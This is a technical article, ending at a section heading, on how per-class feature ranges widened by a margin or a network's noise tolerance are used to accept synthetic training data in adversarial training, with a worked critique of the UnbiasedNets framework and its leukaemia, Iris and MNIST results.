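# Feature ranges and input constraints for valid synthetic data in adversarial training

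## How adversarial training uses synthetic inputs, and why they need limits

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, a program alters inputs to increase the model's error, keeps their correct answers attached, and fits the model to the altered versions. Many systems also add inputs drawn at random or produced by a generative model. All of these inputs are synthetic, meaning computed by a program rather than recorded, so the system needs a rule for choosing which ones to train on. One common rule takes each feature separately, finds its smallest and largest values in the training data, widens that range by a small margin, and accepts any value inside it.

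### The training problem

A classifier takes an input, written as a list of numbers called features, and returns a label from a fixed set. Its behaviour depends on adjustable parameters, $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ is large when the classifier does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss is small.

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even simple models have them. A linear classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\varepsilon$ times the total of the absolute weights. That total grows with the number of features, so an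 image with thousands of pixels can change class even though no pixel has changed much.

In a made-up example, an exam has 20 questions and a pass mark of 10 correct answers, and each record has two features.

| Student | Questions attempted ($a$) | Correct answers ($c$) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 5 | fail |
| Ben | 18 | 8 | fail |
| Cho | 14 | 11 | pass |
| Dev | 19 | 17 | pass |

Suppose the trained model computes the score $0.5a + c - 17.5$ and predicts "pass" when it is above zero. The four records score −6.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 9, so all are classified correctly. An attacker can now change each feature by at most 1. Cho's record moves from (14, 11) to (13, 10) and its score falls to −1, so the model predicts "fail" for a student with 10 correct answers. Ben's record moves to (19, 9) and its score rises to 1, so the model predicts "pass" for a student with 9. Ana's and Dev's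 records are too far from the boundary to flip. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, is therefore 50%.

Adversarial training builds the attacker into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

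Here $D$ is the distribution the data come from, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Usually $S$ contains every change that moves no feature by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The inner maximum finds the most damaging allowed change to each input while the label $y$ stays the same, and the outer minimum picks the parameters with the lowest average loss under those changes.

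On the exam data, after the attacker makes the worst changes of size 1, the logistic loss (a standard loss for two-class problems) averages 0.66 for the score above. It averages 0.24 for the rival score $c - 9.5$, which still labels all four students correctly. The rival score, which ignores the number of attempts, is therefore better under the min-max objective.

No simple formula gives the worst $\delta$ for a neural network, so the program searches for it. The fast gradient sign method changes each feature by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and, after each one, moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. The search matters because training on random noise within the same budget gives much less protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with such noise, and it still misclassified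 90.4% of attacked digits, compared with 17.9% for a network of the same kind trained on attacked inputs.

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports a later result for a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.1, an attack raised the ordinary network's error from about 1% to 71%. After adversarial training, the error under attack was 2.8%. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still count adversarial training among the most effective defences on standard image benchmarks.

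### Three kinds of synthetic example, and where each gets its label

A perturbed copy starts from a real record and keeps its label, as Cho's altered record (13, 10) keeps the label "pass". Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Standard adversarial training keeps making new copies because the worst change depends on the current parameters. A variant that takes less computation runs the attack once over the training set, adds the results, and trains again. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) call this adversarial retraining in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*.

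Some synthetic inputs are drawn from scratch, without starting from a real record. A program picks a random value for each feature inside some region and attaches the region's label. *UnbiasedNets* (Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues, 2023) uses one region per class, so a point drawn from the "fail" region enters the training set as a fail. Because the point isn't based on a real record, its validity depends entirely on the shape of the region.

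A generative model learns the overall pattern of its training data and produces similar examples, each of which needs a label. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) labeled each generated image with a second classifier trained in the ordinary way. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, to generate images of a chosen class, and used that class as the label. To get one million images, they generated five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class.

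Training can combine these kinds of synthetic input. Gowal and colleagues also perturb their generated images during training, and every perturbed version keeps the label that the second classifier gave the original image. One labelling mistake therefore affects a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

### The feature range, the feature box and the relaxed box

Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ in training record $i$. The feature range of $j$ is the interval from its smallest to its largest value in the training data:

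$$R_j = [\,l_j,\ u_j\,], \qquad l_j = \min_i x_{ij}, \quad u_j = \max_i x_{ij}$$

The feature box is the set of all inputs whose every feature lies in its range, $B = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_d$ for $d$ features. The relaxed box widens each range at both ends:

$$B^{\varepsilon} = [\,l_1-\varepsilon,\ u_1+\varepsilon\,] \times \dots \times [\,l_d-\varepsilon,\ u_d+\varepsilon\,]$$

Taking the minimum and maximum over only the records in class $k$ gives $B_k$ and $B_k^{\varepsilon}$. Instead of widening the range by a chosen $\varepsilon$, some methods widen it by the noise tolerance $\Delta$, which is found by testing a trained network. $\Delta$ is the largest perturbation under which the network still correctly classifies the inputs it got right without perturbation.

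For the exam records, with $\varepsilon = 2$:

| Records used | Attempted: range | Attempted: relaxed | Correct: range | Correct: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 12 to 19 | 10 to 21 | 5 to 17 | 3 to 19 |
| Fail (Ana, Ben) | 12 to 18 | 10 to 20 | 5 to 8 | 3 to 10 |
| Pass (Cho, Dev) | 14 to 19 | 12 to 21 | 11 to 17 | 9 to 19 |

The relaxed box is the smallest box that contains every perturbed copy of every record. Checking against this box therefore never rejects a perturbed copy made with the same $\varepsilon$. The check can reject only fresh draws, generated examples, or the results of attacks without a perturbation budget. The box also fits the copies loosely, because it contains points such as (10, 19) that are far from every student, and this extra space grows quickly with the number of features.

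### What "valid" can mean

Papers in this area describe inputs as valid, feasible or realistic. These terms cover three separate criteria, and an input can meet any two without meeting the third.

A synthetic record can lie inside the relaxed box and still contain an impossible value. For example, (21, 15) represents a student who attempted 21 questions in a 20-question exam, but it lies in both the relaxed box for all records and the one for passes. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attack that changes a person's age to 200.

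The input (14, 17) is impossible because it describes 17 correct answers from 14 attempts. Both values come from real records, since Cho attempted 14 questions and Dev got 17 right. The point is inside the pass box before any widening, so only a negative margin could exclude it. He et al. mention age and age group, which also have to change together. A rule that links features like this is a relation constraint, and a box cannot express one. Dyrmishi et al. define the feasible set as all inputs that satisfy a written list of the application's constraints, so an impossible input can still count as feasible if the list omits the constraint it violates.

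A synthetic input can be valid and still have the wrong label. For example, (16, 9) is an ordinary exam result, and a fail. With a budget of 2, it is a perturbed copy of both Cho's record, labelled "pass", and Ben's, labelled "fail". No classifier can match both labels. The point also lies in both relaxed class boxes, so a random draw could give it either label. With a budget of 1, the problem disappears because neither record can cross the pass mark.

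The same thing happens with real data. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits, limiting the change to each pixel, and asked people to label the results. They counted an alteration as successful when at least about 70% of people agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, their automated method succeeded on 21% of images. With a limit of 0.4, it succeeded on 37%, and alterations made by hand succeeded on 88%. One model had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy at 0.4, measured against the original labels. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered images, because meeting the guarantee meant keeping the original label even when the digit had changed.

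MNIST is an extreme case, since it was the only image task on which models had become robust to budgets that large. But on any task, a copied label is safe only while the budget is smaller than the distance from the input to the nearest input that truly belongs to another class, and nobody knows that distance exactly. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) considers inputs whose true label is probabilistic. An attack can shift the probabilities without changing which class is most likely, but the perturbed input keeps the old label, and the mismatch acts as label noise in the training set.

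### Limits known in advance and limits estimated from data

Some limits hold whatever the data look like. A pixel value in a standard image runs from 0 to 255, a percentage from 0 to 100, and the exam has 20 questions. Attack software can enforce such limits directly. The library described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) has an option to clip adversarial examples to the expected input range, and Huang and colleagues project each altered image onto both the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range. A relaxed range should stop at any known limit, because values beyond it, such as a pixel brighter than 255, do not exist. The relaxed range for questions attempted should therefore be 10 to 20, not 10 to 21.

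For most features outside images no such number exists, so the limits have to be estimated from the training data. The estimate depends on who is in the sample. Without Dev, for example, the largest number of correct answers falls from 17 to 11. If the records contain no errors, the observed range can never be wider than the true one and tends to be too narrow, so some widening is reasonable. But the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ describes an attacker and the noise tolerance $\Delta$ describes a network, so neither measures how much of the range the sample missed.

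An estimated box can admit impossible inputs and also exclude possible ones. The relaxed box for the exam admits (21, 15), which cannot happen, and excludes (3, 2), the result of a student who gave up after three questions. Applying the known limit of 20 removes (21, 15), but the box still excludes (3, 2) and still admits (14, 17), in which each value is within range but the combination is impossible. This last problem mostly doesn't arise with images, because any grid of pixel values between 0 and 255 is a valid image, even if it shows only noise.

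## UnbiasedNets: class ranges widened by a network's noise tolerance

UnbiasedNets, a 2023 framework by Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues, gives the fullest written version of the widening rule. It draws random records inside one region per class to make a classifier equally hard to fool on every class. It starts from a trained network, measures how much noise that network withstands, finds which classes fail first, and uses these results to build a new training set for a second network.

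### Robustness bias and its measure

A network can classify every clean record correctly and still be far more sensitive to noise on one class than on another. Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues call this gap robustness bias. Their first example is a small network that uses the activity of a few genes to distinguish two kinds of leukaemia, acute lymphoblastic (ALL) and acute myeloid (AML). It was trained on 27 ALL records and 11 AML records. It made no mistakes on clean inputs, but under noise it misclassified AML records much more often than ALL records. The researchers randomly deleted records from the ALL class until the two classes were the same size, but the retrained networks still favoured one class.

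They therefore define a balanced dataset by density and not by count. Each class should have about the same number of records per unit of volume of its valid input domain. Under this definition the size of the domain matters, since 11 records are dense in a small box and sparse in a large one. The procedure never calculates the density, though. It works from a simpler quantity, the ratio $R_i$ of misclassified to correctly classified records in class $i$ under noise. For $n$ classes, the bias of the network is

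$$B_R = \max_i \left|\, R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j \,\right|$$

With two classes, $B_R$ is the difference between the two ratios. For example, if noise flips 4 of 14 AML records and 2 of 20 ALL records, $R$ is 4/10 = 0.40 for AML and 2/18 = 0.11 for ALL, so $B_R$ is 0.29.

A low $B_R$ means that the network performs similarly on every class, but it may perform badly on all of them. A network that misclassifies half of every class has $R = 1$ for each class, so its $B_R$ is zero, the same as for a network that makes no mistakes. $R$ also grows without limit, because it divides errors by successes. With 14 records, 7 errors give $R = 1$ and 12 errors give $R = 6$.

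### Measuring the noise tolerance

The noise tolerance Δ has to hold for every record that the network classifies correctly, so the record that flips most easily determines it. If only whole-number changes are allowed in the exam records, the score $0.5a + c - 17.5$ has a tolerance of 0, because a change of 1 already flips Ben and Cho. The rival score $c - 9.5$ has a tolerance of 1, because a change of 2 would take Ben from 8 correct answers to 10. Dev could lose 7 correct answers and still pass under the rival score, but Ben and Cho limit the tolerance to 1. The same four records therefore get different widened ranges depending on which model someone trained first.

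UnbiasedNets allows two ways of finding Δ. One is model checking, a software verification technique in which a program explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. The group had already built a model-checking tool, FANNet, in 2020. It translates the network's layers and weights into a system of states and transitions, then checks whether any noise up to a given size changes a label. If some noise does, the model checker returns that noise pattern, called a counterexample. If none does, the program raises the noise limit and checks again. For one leukaemia network, FANNet found a tolerance of ±11%.

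Measuring noise tolerance this way takes a lot of computing time. If noise moves in whole-percent steps, a record with five features has 23⁵, or about 6.4 million, noise patterns within ±11%, and about 3.5 billion within ±40%. In *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) shrank the formal model and split the input region into smaller parts. Their version ran up to 8,000 times faster than FANNet and handled networks with about 80 times as many parameters, including a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. These networks are still tiny compared with image classifiers.

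The other way to estimate the tolerance is a gradient attack such as the fast gradient sign method, which works on much larger networks. But Naseer and colleagues point out that harmful noise may exist even if an attack finds none, so an attack can overstate the tolerance and make the ranges too wide. Where model checking takes too long, or the network tolerates almost no noise, UnbiasedNets sets Δ to zero and keeps the observed ranges. Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues expect this with images, where changing a pixel value by 1 can change the label.

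### Building the new training set

**Widening.** The program takes the range $[l, u]$ of each feature in each class. The new lower limit is the minimum of four numbers, and the new upper limit is their maximum:

$$l' = \min(l-\Delta,\ l+\Delta,\ u-\Delta,\ u+\Delta), \qquad u' = \max(l-\Delta,\ l+\Delta,\ u-\Delta,\ u+\Delta)$$

Since $l \le u$ and Δ is never negative, the smallest of the four values is always $l - \Delta$ and the largest is always $u + \Delta$, so the relaxed range for one class is $[\,l-\Delta,\ u+\Delta\,]$. The justification is that the network still classifies a record correctly after any noise within its tolerance, but that guarantee covers only points within Δ of a real record, not the whole relaxed box.

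The units also don't match. The experiments measured noise as a percentage of each input value, from 1% to 40%, while the formula adds one constant to every feature, and Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues give no conversion. For a feature that runs from 100 to 2,000, a tolerance of 11% lowers the bottom by 11 and raises the top by 220, so no single Δ gives the same range. A four-way minimum is useful for percentage noise because multiplying a negative number by a larger factor gives a lower result. At 11%, a range from −100 to 50 becomes −111 to 55.5.

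The difference is large on the leukaemia data. Naseer (2025), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, a dissertation that also restates UnbiasedNets, tabulates variances for the five input features. Among AML records, these give a standard deviation of about 108 for the second feature and about 1,507 for the fifth. A Δ of 100 would be nearly one standard deviation for the second feature and about a fifteenth of one for the fifth. Naseer argues that noise models that use one size for all inputs suit such networks poorly, and prefers noise proportional to each value.

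Even a proportional margin may be wrong at one end, because the widening rule moves both ends by the same amount and a feature can be more sensitive to noise in one direction than the other. *Link between Bias, Node Sensitivity and Long-Tail Distribution in trained DNNs* (2023), a poster by Naseer and Shafique, examined the same kind of leukaemia network one feature at a time, and the dissertation gives the details. In networks trained on the full dataset, the fifth feature was the most sensitive to negative noise on AML records but almost insensitive to positive noise.

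**Removing overlaps.** The ranges of two classes often overlap, and the next step removes the overlap because a value in it could belong to either class. If class $i$ has the range $[l_i, u_i]$ and class $j$ the range $[l_j, u_j]$, with $l_i < l_j < u_i < u_j$, class $i$ keeps $[l_i, l_j]$ and class $j$ keeps $[u_i, u_j]$. If the range of $j$ lies inside that of $i$, $j$ keeps its range and $i$ keeps the pieces on either side.

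The paper's worked example contains a mistake. It starts from a feature with valid values from 0 to 10, a range of [2, 8] for class $i$ and a range of [7, 10] for class $j$. The theorem gives [2, 7] for class $i$ and [8, 10] for class $j$, but the paper prints [0, 7] for class $i$. That would let the program draw values between 0 and 2, where class $i$ has no records, and it contradicts the theorem's statement that the new range lies inside the old one.

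With the correct numbers, neither class gets synthetic values between 7 and 8, where the classes are hardest to tell apart. The step therefore avoids wrong labels by leaving out data where it would help the classifier most.

It also works on one feature at a time, which removes more than it has to. Widen the exam ranges by 1, the tolerance of the rival score:

| | Fail, widened | Pass, widened | Fail, overlap removed | Pass, overlap removed |
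|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 11 to 19 | 13 to 20 | 11 to 13 | 19 to 20 |
| Correct answers | 4 to 9 | 10 to 18 | 4 to 9 | 10 to 18 |

The number of correct answers already separates the two classes, so no synthetic record could have been ambiguous, but the program still cuts the ranges for the number of questions attempted. Every synthetic fail now has at most 13 attempted questions, and every synthetic pass has at least 19. A classifier that predicted "pass" for anyone who attempted more than 16 questions would classify every synthetic record correctly but misclassify Ben and Cho.

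The third step is meant to limit the effect of outliers, which stretch a feature's range. It uses k-means clustering to group records around central points, then picks the few features whose farthest record lies closest to its centre and tightens their ranges further. This is an odd choice because outliers increase that distance, so the features with the worst outliers are the least likely to have their ranges tightened.

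For each class, the program draws a value for every feature independently and uniformly at random from that feature's range. It sets the number of new records by comparing each class's percentage of misclassified records in the noise tests with that of the class that fared best, and the worst-hit class gets the most. Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues note that someone who knew a feature's actual distribution could draw from that instead.

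To keep the network from overfitting to crowded regions, the program removes near-duplicates by grouping each class's records into clusters and keeping one record from each cluster. This can delete real records as well as synthetic ones. The description calls for $1/x$ clusters to remove a share $x$ of the records, but this must be a mistake, because removing half would then leave two records per class, however large the class is. Removing half of $m$ records takes $m/2$ clusters.

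Independent draws do not preserve correlations between features, so the last step compares the correlations in the new data with those in the original training data. If they differ by more than a threshold of $t$ percent, the program discards the batch and draws again. The threshold comes from the difference between the correlations in the training data and those in the test data.

This is the only step that looks at features together, and it is a weak filter. Within one class, independent draws have zero correlation on average, so a batch matches a real within-class correlation only by chance, which happens often in small batches. With 16 records, the measured correlation between two unrelated features typically strays about 0.26 from zero, and with 1,000 records only about 0.03. Redrawing until a batch passes is therefore practical only with few features and few records. The check also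 passes or fails a whole batch, so an impossible record gets through if the rest of the batch has reasonable correlations.

### Counterexamples set the quantities

UnbiasedNets and adversarial training both use attacks, but adversarial training trains on the attacked record, such as Cho's at (13, 10), while UnbiasedNets would only add one to its count of misclassified passes. That count helps determine how many synthetic passes the program draws. The program draws them from anywhere in the final pass ranges, which need not include (13, 10) or any point near it. In the exam example, the ranges left after overlap removal include neither (13, 10) nor any point near it.

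The second network therefore trains on an input that fooled the first only if a random draw happens to produce it. The attack runs once, against the first network, rather than throughout training. The advantage is that the output is an ordinary dataset, which works with any training algorithm. Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that adversarial training widens the gap between classes, which they set out to close.

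### Results on leukaemia and Iris

The first test used the leukaemia data, with 38 training records, 34 test records and five gene features, and a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The second test used Iris, a dataset of flower measurements from three species with equal numbers of records. It had 120 training records and 30 test records, and the network had two hidden layers of 15 neurons. Every network reached at least 90% accuracy on both training and test data, and the team repeated each method 10 times.

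The paper compares UnbiasedNets with four standard ways of balancing class sizes. Random undersampling deletes records from the larger class, and random oversampling duplicates records from the smaller one. SMOTE and ADASYN create new records between existing ones. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of $B_R$, where lower is better, and its rows are sorted by the leukaemia figure, lowest first.

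| Training data | Leukaemia | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| UnbiasedNets | 0.1236 ± 0.05 | 0.4906 ± 0.15 |
| SMOTE | 0.1452 ± 0.08 | 0.7709 ± 0.72 |
| Random undersampling | 0.1710 ± 0.07 | 0.5042 ± 0.11 |
| Random oversampling | 0.2213 ± 0.07 | 0.8059 ± 0.36 |
| Original | 0.2228 | 0.4732 |
| ADASYN | 0.2434 ± 0.06 | not suited to the dataset |

On leukaemia, UnbiasedNets cut the bias by 45%. On Iris the bias rose from 0.4732 to 0.4906, well within the spread between repeats. Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues describe the framework as outperforming the alternatives on both datasets, but on Iris this is true only if the original data don't count as an alternative. The Iris comparison is also uneven. The standard methods need unequal classes, so the team created them by picking half of the records at random, and the rival networks may have done worse partly because they had less real data.

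The most relevant test of the widened range is the comparison with SMOTE on leukaemia. SMOTE creates each record between two real records of a class, so its records always stay within that class's observed feature ranges, while UnbiasedNets can draw values outside them. Any benefit from going beyond the observed ranges should therefore appear in this comparison. UnbiasedNets scored 0.1236 and SMOTE 0.1452, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08. Ten repeats are too few to distinguish these scores, and the methods also differ in other ways.

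The test set is also small, with 14 AML records. At a single noise level, misclassifying two of them instead of three lowers the AML ratio from 0.27 to 0.17, a change as large as the whole improvement from 0.2228 to 0.1236.

One also cannot tell from a lower $B_R$ which class's performance changed. In the dissertation, Naseer trained ten leukaemia networks on the full data and ten on data with the extra ALL records deleted at random, then used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance of a correct label under noise of up to ±20%. The networks trained on the full data were weak on AML, as before. The networks trained on the reduced data treated the two classes about equally under small noise, but under large noise they favoured AML, classifying it almost perfectly while their performance on ALL began to fall.

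### What the ablation found

Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues also tested the two halves of the framework separately on the leukaemia data, again with 10 repeats. They only added synthetic AML records in one version and only deleted ALL records in the other, using clusters to choose which ones to keep. Both reduced the bias. Deletion alone reduced it most, followed by synthetic records alone, which did slightly better than the full framework.

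The dataset sizes can be roughly inferred from the training schedules, because the team used more passes through the data for smaller datasets. The original network had 40 passes at each of two learning rates, the deletion version 69 and the synthetic version 28. By that scaling, the deletion version had about 22 records, or 11 per class, and the synthetic version about 54, or 27 per class. If that is right, deletion by clusters kept as many records as random undersampling did, and beat it by choosing them better. The best result on this dataset used no synthetic records, and so no widened range.

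UnbiasedNets keeps the synthetic half, rather than relying on deletion alone, because networks generally do better in practice with more data. That is a reasonable concern with 38 patients, but the experiments can't settle it because the paper gives accuracy only as above 90% for every network.

### Why it failed on MNIST

The team then tested the framework on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each and ten classes. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, to 98.78% test accuracy and attacked every test image once with the fast gradient sign method. The network's $B_R$ was 0.84, although the ten classes are almost equal in size. The framework could not reduce this value because the ranges were too wide for random draws to look like digits, so it never produced an acceptable set of synthetic images.

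UnbiasedNets explains that real images of one digit differ in position, slant and thickness, so almost every pixel takes almost every value in some image of the class. A pixel near the middle is black in some images of a 3 and white in others, and the same is true of a 7, so its range is close to the full 0 to 255 for both digits. Overlap removal can do little when ranges coincide, because its theorems require one range to start or end before the other. Drawing every pixel uniformly from the full range produces an image of static.

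The correlation check did reject such images, but it no longer had a usable threshold. With 784 pixels there are 306,936 pairs to compare. The threshold is supposed to come from the percentage difference between the correlations in MNIST's own training and test sets, which was on the order of 10⁴. Percentage differences become this large when the base is near zero, as it is for many pairs of distant pixels. For example, a correlation that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has changed by 9,900%. A threshold that loose would accept any image, while a tighter one would reject real digits.

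Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues suggest processing the images first and setting limits on groups of correlated features instead of single pixels. They also suggest explicit rules for what makes a digit, such as the single closed loop of a 0 and the extra arc that turns it into a 6.

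## What a widened range lets in

UnbiasedNets widens every class range by the noise tolerance Δ before drawing synthetic records. Its experiments could not isolate the effect of this step, but much of that effect can be worked out with elementary probability and geometry.

### How much of a class the observed range misses

Suppose a class has $n$ recorded values of one feature and a new value arrives. Assume the values are continuous, so that no two are equal, and exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. Each of the $n+1$ values then has the same chance, $1/(n+1)$, of being the largest, and the same chance of being the smallest. The new value falls outside the observed range only if it is one or the other, so

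$$P(\text{new value inside the range}) = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Whatever the shape of the distribution, a range taken from 39 records covers a new value 95% of the time, while a range taken from two records, such as the passing students Cho and Dev, covers one a third of the time.

These figures are averages over all possible samples, and the range from a single sample can cover much less of the class. A proof in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) implies that the share of the class inside the range has a Beta$(n-1, 2)$ distribution. For 11 records the average share is 83%, but about one sample in nine produces a range that covers less than 70%.

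One out-of-range value puts a record outside the feature box, so the box excludes more real records as features are added. The leukaemia data had five gene features, with 27 training records for ALL and 11 for AML. If the genes were independent, the box would cover $(26/28)^5$, or 69%, of new ALL patients and $(10/12)^5$, or 40%, of new AML patients. One would then expect about eight of the 14 AML patients in the test set to lie outside the box for their own disease. The best reason for widening the ranges is that a rule that rejects most real patients is too strict.

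Genes are rarely independent, though. The new patient lies outside the box exactly when they have the largest or smallest value of some gene among all $n+1$ patients, the new one and the $n$ recorded ones. Each of these patients is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of being outside is the average number of patients with at least one extreme value, divided by $n+1$. Five genes have ten extremes. If the genes rise and fall together, the same two patients have all ten, and coverage goes back up to the single-gene figures of 93% and 83%. Strong negative correlation has the same effect, since the patient with the highest value of one gene then has the lowest value of another. In the worst case, ten different patients have the ten extremes, and coverage drops to 64% for ALL and 17% for AML.

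Widening helps most when the true range has hard ends. If values are spread evenly over their true range, and each end of the observed range moves out by a fraction $w$ of its width, coverage of one feature rises to

$$1 - \frac{2}{(n+1)(1+w)^{\,n-1}}$$

With $w = 0.05$ and five independent features, the figure rises from 69% to 90% for ALL and from 40% to 58% for AML. Features with long tails gain less, because values missing from the sample can lie far beyond its largest value.

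### How fast the box grows

Widening each side of a range by 5% of its width makes the range 1.1 times as long, so the volume of a box with $d$ features grows by a factor of $1.1^d$. The table also shows what happens to synthetic records drawn uniformly from the widened box, as in UnbiasedNets.

| Features | Volume multiplied by | Draws outside the observed box | Average number of features out of range per draw |
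|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 38% | 0.5 |
| 28 | 14 | 93% | 2.5 |
| 784 | about 10³² | practically all | 71 |

With a smaller margin, the volume still grows with the number of features, but more slowly. Widening 784 features by 1% per side multiplies the volume by about 5.5 million. MNIST pixel ranges already nearly fill the known limits, so there is little room to widen them.

In a class of 1,000 records with 28 features, a new real record has at most a 5.6% chance of falling outside the observed box, because at most 56 of the 1,001 records, counting the new one, can set a feature's minimum or maximum. A uniform draw from the widened box falls outside the observed box 93% of the time, so a margin meant for a few unusual real records holds most of the synthetic ones.

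### Corners far from every record

Suppose two records of the same class are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the perturbation budget is 0.1. The perturbed copies of each record fill a square with sides of 0.2 around it. The relaxed box runs from −0.1 to 1.1 on both features, so it contains the corner (1.1, −0.1). That corner differs from (0, 0) by 1.1 on the first feature and from (1, 1) by 1.1 on the second, which is 11 times the budget. The two squares cover a total area of 0.08 and the box covers 1.44, so no allowed perturbation can reach about 94% of the box.

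The gap in volume between the relaxed box and the perturbed copies grows with the number of features. With 27 records, five features whose ranges have width 1, and a budget of 0.05, the perturbed copies fill a volume of at most $27 \times 0.1^5 = 0.00027$, while the relaxed box has a volume of 1.61. Fewer than one in 5,000 uniform draws from the box would land within the budget of a real record.

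A network's noise tolerance describes its behaviour only inside the small squares, not in the corner. The network might classify the corner correctly, incorrectly, or correctly for a bad reason. The two records also lie on a diagonal, as strongly correlated data do. This correlation raises the box's coverage but leaves most of the box empty.

Chemists have met this problem with the same box. They build models that predict a compound's properties from a few numerical descriptors of its structure, and they need to know which new compounds the model can handle. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, compared several rules on models that predict how strongly chemicals build up in living organisms. The models had five descriptors and 378 training compounds. For one of them, the rules excluded these numbers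 of new compounds:

| Region the rule accepts | Excluded, first test set (95) | Excluded, second test set (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature box | 0 | 2 |
| Box along the data's main directions of variation | 2 | 3 |
| Convex hull, the smallest convex region around the data | 22 | 31 |
| Region where training compounds are dense | 29 | 46 |

The first row agrees with the coverage formula, which predicts that at most 2.5 of the 95 compounds would fall outside on average. The other rows show how much of the box is sparsely populated or outside the hull. But tighter regions can also exclude compounds that the model could handle. In the first test set, the model's predictions were slightly better for the 22 compounds outside the hull than for those inside. In the second set, the errors were larger for excluded compounds under all four rules, and the gap was widest for the two that the plain box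 excluded.

That is a respectable result for the box as a filter on real compounds, because real compounds rarely fall in its impossible corners. A random generator samples in proportion to volume, so most of its samples land in the corners and the margin. The box can therefore be a tolerable check on incoming data but a poor source of new data.

Some methods still use boxes but enclose less empty space. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used boxes to warn when an image classifier receives a kind of image that was not in its training data. For each class, they recorded the values inside the network, grouped them into clusters, and put a box around each cluster. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) were in separate clusters, the widened boxes would be the two small squares. They also tried octagons, which add limits on the sums and differences of each pair of values and would exclude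 the corner (1.1, −0.1). In their digit tests, boxes on four layers of the network detected more unfamiliar images than octagons on one layer, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. They warn that a point inside a box may not belong to the box's class.

Another option is to add a second check. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a paper on a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, combines the feature box with leverage, which measures distance from the centre of the data and accounts for correlation. The paper sets the leverage limit at $3(p+1)/n$ for $p$ descriptors and $n$ compounds. Suppose 100 records have two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) could both be inside the box, but the second goes against the trend. Its leverage is about 0.9, ten times the limit of 0.09, while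 the first point's leverage is well below the limit.

### Why the network cannot vouch for its own labels

Using Δ to justify labels is a problem even right next to a real record, not only in the corner. When UnbiasedNets measures the tolerance, it counts a noisy input as correct if the network still gives it the clean record's label. It doesn't check whether a patient with the altered gene values would really have that type of leukaemia. The measurement shows that the network's answer is stable, but the widening step treats that answer as true.

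An extreme case shows the circularity. A network that answers "fail" for every student classifies Ana and Ben correctly, and no amount of noise changes its answer. Since the tolerance counts only correctly classified records, it is unlimited, and the rule would keep widening every range. UnbiasedNets would not start from such a poor network, but a good one can have the same defect on a single feature. For example, the exam score $c - 9.5$ ignores the number of questions attempted. If someone measured its tolerance separately for each feature, the margin for attempted questions would have no limit, and a synthetic student could attempt 500 questions in a 20-question exam.

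Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing with real digits, where a network with guaranteed tolerance kept the old label after the digit had changed. A network that has learned to ignore an important feature tolerates large changes in it. The rule then produces more training records in which that feature varies freely, and a second network trained on them learns to ignore it too. The first network's confidence is no safeguard, since networks often give confident answers far from their training data.

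Avoiding this circularity requires information from outside the network. In the exam example, the pass mark provides it, since anyone can compare the number of correct answers with 10. Gene data has no such rule, so a label for an unrecorded combination of values has to come from an expert, a laboratory test, or at least a model that someone has checked on real cases of that kind.

### One faulty record

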